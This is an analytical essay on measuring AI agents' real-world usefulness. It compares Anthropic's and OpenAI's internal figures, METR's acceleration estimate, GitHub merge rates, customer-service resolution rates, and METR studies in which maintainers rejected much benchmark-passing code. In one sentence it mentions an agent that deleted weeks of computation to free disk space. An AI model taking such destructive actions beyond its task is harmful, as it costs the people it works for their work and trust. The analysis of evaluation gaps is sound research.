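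Two other figures from 2026 appear comparable to OpenAI's 46%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. On the first measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI.

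*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) describes a measure that counts Claude as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt, even though humans supervise the work. Anthropic weights each task by human working time, so a ten-hour task counts ten times as much as a one-hour task. Claude itself provides some of the ratings.

The other number comes from an outside organization, METR, which estimated that since October 2025 the capabilities of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff worked inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according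 to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment apart from free tokens.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 46% (October) | 26% (August) | 1.9 times the earlier rate |
| What it measures | Share of delegated 2–4 hour tasks that agents completed | Share of all AI research and development that Claude led | Growth in the scores of Anthropic's models |
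| Human help during the task | Counts against the agent | Supervision allowed | Not relevant |
| Basis for the verdict | A model-based classifier | Ratings, partly by Claude | Benchmark scores |

One laboratory's agents can have a lower success rate than another's and still do a larger share of the work. Suppose two laboratories each have 100 tasks of equal length. The first delegates 30 to agents, which complete 24, for a success rate of 80% and a 24% share of the work. The second delegates 80 and its agents complete 32, for a success rate of 40% and a 32% share. Anthropic's 26% therefore doesn't show whether Claude is more or less capable than OpenAI's agents.

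The 26% of the work that Claude led also explains only part of METR's figure. If it had taken people no time at all, the other 74% would still have taken 74% of the time, so the same staff could have worked at most 1.35 times as fast. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which alone would make the work about 1.7 times as fast as before. The comparison is rough, since the dates differ and a point on a benchmark scale isn't a unit of work. The rest of the speedup from AI presumably comes from tasks that people still led with AI's help, or from experiments that nobody previously had time for. This fits METR's conclusion, as Globaia summarises it, that AI has sped up the work mainly by assisting researchers and can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

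METR's estimate has the advantage of measuring how fast models improve, since a laboratory could delegate and complete more tasks without its models improving any faster. But it measures improvement by benchmark scores on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index, so it covers only well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits this limit when it describes Anthropic as developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

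The estimate also depends on choices in the analysis. According to Bot Mutiny, reasonable alternatives gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier rate. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. METR says this drop may have occurred because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models, which made its growth look slower when those models were included, or because the figures for Anthropic's earlier models were too low.

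Outsiders can't settle whether progress has sped up, because the case for a speed-up relies partly on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone would fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR lists in a table which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kind is missing. Mowshowitz takes the redactions as a hint that the full case is stronger than the published one. That may be right, but METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

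### Accepted code on GitHub

On GitHub, outsiders can see whether maintainers accept an agent's work. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers had written with Claude Code for 157 open-source projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of similar requests written by people. About 55% of the merged agent requests, or roughly 46% of all the agent requests, went in without further changes. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) covered more than 456,000 pull requests by five coding agents and also found that maintainers accepted agents' requests less often than people's. Newer models have since replaced those used in both studies, and the rates may be quite different now.

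A developer first chooses which tasks to give the agent, then decides whether each result is worth submitting. Discarded attempts never reach GitHub, so the acceptance rate leaves them out. If an agent attempts 100 changes, the developer discards 40, and maintainers merge 50 of the other 60, the acceptance rate is 83% although only half the attempts were merged.

Rejection isn't a reliable sign of failure either. Maintainers may turn down working code because somebody else has already fixed the problem, or because the change is too large to review. Merged code can still contain a bug that takes months to appear. A better measure would be how often developers revert a merged change or repair the same lines within a fixed period, though they also rewrite good code when a project's plans change.

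### What counts as a resolved conversation

Companies that sell customer-service agents usually advertise a resolution rate, the share of conversations the agent settled without passing them to a person, but definitions vary. Intercom counts a conversation with its agent Fin as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves without asking for more help. Zendesk waits for a period without activity, 72 hours in its messaging product, and then has a language model check whether the agent dealt with the request.

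Suppose the airline's agent handles 1,000 conversations. It passes 200 to staff and solves the passenger's problem in 650, and in the other 150 the passenger gives up. If every passenger who leaves without being passed to staff counts as satisfied, the resolution rate is 80%. A perfect check of the logs would give 65%. The 150 could include passengers whom the agent wrongly refused the $412 they were owed.

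The seller may also have a financial interest in how a resolution is defined. Intercom has charged customers $0.99 for each resolution. This is fairer to a buyer than charging for every conversation, but a generous definition earns the seller more money.

A resolution rate also depends on which conversations are counted. Intercom calculates the rate for its agent, Fin, from only the conversations in which Fin took part, which may be a fraction of those a company receives. An agent that takes part in half of all conversations and resolves two thirds of them has resolved one third of the total. Companies often keep sensitive or complicated requests away from the agent, so it might not resolve two thirds of all requests if it received every one. A buyer who wants to compare two products should run both on a random share of the same incoming requests and count how many customers contact the company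 again about the same issue by any route, including telephone.

### How teams check agents at work

Most teams don't rely on a single published rate. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners for *Measuring Agents in Production* and studied 20 deployed systems in more detail. For 74% of the deployed agents in the survey, teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the work. Reliability was the hardest problem in development, partly because teams struggled to tell whether an agent's output was correct.

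The same survey found that 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Teams had deliberately kept the work short and easy to control. A high success rate on such short, supervised work gives little indication of how an agent would do on an eight-hour task like those OpenAI's researchers delegate. The survey took place in 2025, and the limit has probably risen since, but the respondents had chosen to build agents and were willing to discuss them. Teams that had tried an agent and abandoned it would be harder to reach.

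Agents can work unsupervised for longer without succeeding less often. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic also examined its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The two changes together are more convincing than either alone, because inattention could explain the drop in interventions but not the higher success rate. The selection problem remains, though, since staff chose the tasks, and they had four more months of practice by December.

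## Comparing test scores with results in practice

Benchmark scores and success rates from real use usually come from different tasks, so the difference between them is weak evidence of how far tests overstate an agent's usefulness. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared internal data on agents at OpenAI and Google with time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. For the same models, the extrapolated 80% horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For the strongest models on 1 September, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's figure, which would make OpenAI's figure about 12 minutes.

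The ratio of 33 reflects more than the difference in difficulty between real work and benchmark work, although Naam may be right that real work is much harder for agents. METR did not measure most of the benchmark horizons, which Naam derives from an index of general capability. For the real work, researchers picked the tasks themselves, and OpenAI's success rates count only work that agents finished without help.

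A fair comparison requires judging the same work twice, once with the benchmark's tests and once by the standard of the people who would use it. METR has done this in two studies, both on software.

### One agent's code, tested and then reviewed

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real issues from two open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, which has about 8 million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, which has about 100,000. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours per issue, and 1.3 hours on average. The agent ran in a basic harness with the project already installed, and could not see the tests the developers had written for their own solutions.

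The agent passed those tests in 38% of its runs, plus or minus 19 points. METR's researchers then picked one run per task at random and reviewed 15 of the results by hand to judge whether the project could merge the code without substantial extra work. None of the 15 met that standard, including the four that had passed every test.

| Fault | Runs that passed the tests (4) | Runs that failed the tests (11) |
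|---|---|---|
| The main function is missing or wrong | 1 of 4 | 100% |
| The agent wrote too few tests of its own | 4 of 4 | 91% |
| Documentation is missing or below the project's standard | 3 of 4 | 89% |
| Formatting or type errors | 3 of 4 | 73% |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 2 of 4 | 64% |

Except for the one in the first row, the faults were about as common in code that passed the tests as in code that failed, so passing gave little information about the rest of the job. All 15 solutions had at least three of the five faults.

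One of the tasks was to write a function that cuts text by visible characters, so that an emoji built from several codes stays whole. The project's 26 tests for this function mostly compare its output with the expected text. The agent wrote its own routine for finding where characters begin and end, and added type checks for every input. The developer's version has no type checks and calls a separate function to count the characters. Tests of the output can't show which version the project's maintainers would rather keep in the long term.

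Four passing solutions are a very small sample. If half of all passing solutions were usable, all four would still be unusable about 6% of the time. The standard was also high, because both projects are large and mature and expect thorough tests and documentation, which a single-use script doesn't need.

METR also estimated how long a person would need to repair each solution. The average was 42 minutes overall and 26 minutes for the solutions that had passed, which is about a third of the time the original developers spent on the whole task. METR made these estimates by comparing the agent's code with the developer's finished solution, and calls them very rough.

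### Maintainers' verdicts on SWE-bench solutions

The second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), is larger and relied on the judgement of people who decide what gets merged instead of METR's own. Four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest, reviewed 296 solutions that agents had written for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Of these solutions, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The agents used five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

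The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and did not know who had written what. METR told them to ignore missing tests, since nobody had asked the agents to write any, so the fault that all four passing solutions had shared in 2025 no longer counted. The maintainers could not use the projects' usual automatic checks because METR had to restore each project to its state at the time of the issue.

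As a control, METR mixed in 47 human-written solutions that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. On average, they rated the human solutions as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections must have been over minor problems. Without the control, readers would have blamed the agents for rejections that were due to the maintainers' strictness.

METR therefore divides every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose solutions the maintainers would merge in 34% of cases gets an adjusted score of 50%. Before this adjustment, the agents' maintainer scores were on average 34.9 points lower than their test scores. After it, the difference was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7.

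METR's totals imply that the maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the agents' passing solutions. Dividing by 68%, the acceptance rate for human code, raises this to about 56%, which is why METR says that roughly half would not be merged. The 68% is uncertain because it comes from a sample of 47, which has a margin of error of about 13 points. METR's error bars do not include this uncertainty. If the true rate for human code were 81% or 55%, the adjusted rate for the agents would be about 47% or 69%. The agents did worse than the human developers in either case, but METR's figure of half is only approximate.

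METR repeated the analysis with a lower bar, counting a solution as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The scores were still about half of those from the tests, so strictness about final details doesn't explain the gap. The maintainers also didn't become harsher as they saw the same issue again from different models. The gap varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, so it would be unwise to assume a 24-point gap for another codebase.

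METR also converted both sets of results into 50% time horizons:

| Model | Horizon according to the tests | Horizon according to maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The tests overstate Sonnet 4.5's horizon about sevenfold, which is largely the same finding as the 24-point gap on a different scale. Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a moderate drop in success at every length greatly shortens the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified also cover a narrow range of lengths, and METR had to extrapolate beyond them. The individual figures are therefore uncertain, though METR considers it well established that the tests give much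 longer horizons.

The study does not firmly establish whether the gap is growing. Adjusted scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores from tests, but with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the code didn't solve the problem, it broke something else, or its quality was too low. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got many more solutions past the tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found that more of them didn't really solve the problem. Maintainers accepted Opus 4's solutions hardly more often than 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of its failures were milder because the code worked and was only badly written. Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where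 GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models. The newest of these models is more than a year old, and the trend suggests that today's models would do better with the same maintainers.

### Why a working solution may save no time

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers who worked on their own projects and could use AI tools for only some tasks. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, a summary of the group's work, reports that the developers were 19% slower with AI. The result surprised both METR and outside experts because the best models of the time could already solve 40 to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified unaided.

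The 18 tasks in METR's first comparison came from projects in this trial, so they can help show where the time was lost. The tasks took developers 78 minutes on average, and METR estimated that a person could repair the agent's solution in 42, which would save 36 minutes per task. But that estimate is for somebody who has the finished solution to compare with. A developer at work also has to write the request, wait for the agent, read unfamiliar code, and decide whether to repair it or start again. If this extra work takes more than 36 minutes, the agent slows the developer down. For code that passes every test, METR estimated a repair time of only 26 minutes, which raises the limit to about 52 minutes.

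The gap between tests and review only partly explains the slowdown in the trial. The trial measured developers working with AI tools, while the comparison used an agent working alone, and METR says only that the gap makes the slowdown "slightly less surprising".

METR started a follow-up trial to see whether newer tools had changed the result, but found it hard to interpret because some developers withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up. They didn't want to risk having to do those tasks by hand. This left the tasks where AI helps less, so the trial would underestimate the benefit.

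Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes the time per task misleading. If a developer starts three agents at nine o'clock and finishes all three tasks at eleven, each task is recorded as taking two hours. If each task would have taken one hour by hand, the trial data would show that AI doubled the time per task, even though the developer completed three hours of work in two hours.

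The fixed research task that METR piloted in November avoids both problems. Every participant does the same task, so participants can't choose which tasks to withhold, and METR counts active human time instead of elapsed time. But the pilot had no group working without AI.

### Which explanations fit the evidence

**Quality standards that the tests leave out.** This explanation has the most direct support. In 2025, the most common faults in passing code were thin tests, poor documentation and bad formatting, which the hidden tests don't check for. In 2026, maintainers rejected working code because of its style. Missing standards can't be the whole explanation, because maintainers also rejected passing code that didn't solve the problem or that broke something else, and better tests would have caught those faults.

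The issue never mentioned many of the qualities that the solutions lacked. A regular contributor knows that the project expects documentation, but an agent may have to be told. METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the remaining problems. If so, the gap is partly due to incomplete instructions. Its first study gives some reason to doubt this, because the passing solutions all had too few tests even after the researchers had spent a few hours improving the agent's instructions, mainly on testing its work and using version control.

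Unstated requirements can also lower a test score, as the faulty SWE-bench tasks showed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* attributes these omissions to people having written the issues and solutions for each other, often in long discussions. A vague description may therefore make an agent's work more likely to fail both the tests and the maintainers' review, so its net effect on the gap between the two results is unclear.

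Most jobs depend on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge, which agents often lack. In a company where half the requirements were never written down, this missing context would probably widen the gap between test scores and results in practice. It can hardly explain the gap METR found in 2025, though. METR read all 18 issues and judged that none required private knowledge, since both projects discuss everything in public and document it well.

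Agents did worse on the messier of METR's standard tasks. The studies that compared test results with review left out most of this mess, because the agents worked in environments that METR or Epoch AI had set up for them, on issues that someone had already shown to be solvable. The gap between test results and review would probably be larger in messier systems.

In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues report that among tasks that take people equally long, agents do somewhat worse on the more expensive ones, and that the results on these are closer to OpenAI's internal figures. This suggests that the choice of benchmark tasks explains part of the gap between METR's horizons and OpenAI's success rates. It doesn't show why agents do worse on expensive tasks, since a task can be expensive because it needs a lot of computation, a complicated setup or an expert to grade it. OpenAI's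 researchers were also doing different work from METR's agents, so the closer match is weaker evidence than two assessments of the same code would be.

**Rare but serious failures.** Neither study could measure failures that are rare but serious. If one solution in 1,000 did serious damage, a sample of 265 would have only about a one-in-four chance of including a case, and a maintainer who rejects bad code prevents the damage before it can be measured. Such failures also barely affect a success rate. In an invented example, an agent saves 20 minutes on each of 1,000 tasks, or 333 hours in total, but once causes a fault that takes 400 hours to repair. Its success rate is 99.9%, but the repair takes longer than all the time it saved. The agent that deleted weeks of computation to free up disk space shows that such failures happen, but one case doesn't show how common they are.

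Time spent reviewing an agent's work doesn't make the work worse, so it can't explain why the maintainers rejected it. Review time may well be the largest part of a separate gap, between how much of the agent's work succeeds and how much time it saves. The developer trial is consistent with this but didn't measure the effect of review time separately.

### Reasons the tests may undersell agents

In both of METR's comparisons, each agent submitted one attempt and got no feedback. The human solutions in the control group had normally been revised in response to comments before the project merged them, so the maintainers were comparing first drafts with finished work. METR says that people and agents did not work under equal conditions, and it does not claim to have found a limit on what the agents can do.

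The harnesses were also simple. The 2025 agent could view, search and edit files and run commands, but it had no tools designed for its model and didn't make several attempts in parallel. METR thinks a better harness, or instructions with good examples from the project, could have narrowed the gap considerably.

Users also choose which work to delegate and which results to submit, and they can revise a result when a maintainer objects. This probably helps explain why maintainers merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests in the 2025 GitHub study, more than twice the raw acceptance rate in METR's review. The tasks and projects also differed between the two.

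Finally, graders reject some valid work. METR had the maintainers review 31 solutions that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid work for only one issue, or 3.7%. The sample was small and not random. If it were treated as random, the result would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 18%. About 44% of the agents' runs failed the tests, so even 18% of those would add only 8 points to the share of acceptable work, which would narrow the 24-point gap but not close it. The correction could be much larger on benchmarks with more faulty tests, such as SWE-bench Pro.

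### From a 70% score to usable work and back

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company has 100 software tasks that each take a developer 80 minutes by hand. An agent attempts them all, and 70 of its solutions pass the tests.

A developer reviews all 100 solutions. Of the 70 that passed, 40 are good enough to merge, 20 work but are badly written or undocumented, and 10 don't solve the problem. Of the 30 that failed, 2 are valid solutions that the tests wrongly rejected. The company can therefore use 42% of the solutions, compared with the test score of 70%.

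The developer then writes a short comment on each of the other 58 solutions and sends them back to the agent. The agent repairs 16 of the 20 badly written solutions, because it only has to do what the comment says. It also repairs 2 of the 10 that had passed without solving the problem, and 5 of the 28 that had rightly failed. This brings the total to 65 usable solutions, close to the original score of 70, though some are for tasks the agent had first failed.

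Whether the company saves time depends on how long a review takes. The table assumes that a comment takes 5 minutes to write, that a second review takes as long as the first, and that the developer does every remaining task from scratch.

| | Usable solutions | Total human time, 10-minute reviews | Total human time, 40-minute reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | none | 133 hours | 133 hours |
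| Agent, one review | 42 | 94 hours | 144 hours |
| Agent, one round of feedback | 65 | 78 hours | 157 hours |

With quick reviews, the agent saves the company 39 hours, and feedback saves another 16. With slow reviews, the agent has the same success rate but adds 11 hours of work. Feedback then raises the share of usable work from 42% to 65% but increases the time lost, because commenting on and rereading 58 solutions takes 43.5 hours and saves the developer only about 31.

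The company could do better by reviewing only the 70 solutions that pass the tests. At 40 minutes each, the reviews would take 47 hours and yield 40 usable solutions. Writing those 40 by hand would take 53 hours, so the agent would save about 7 hours instead of adding 11. This saving depends on having the tests beforehand. In SWE-bench, they come from developers who had already solved the problem, but a company with a new problem would first have to write its own.
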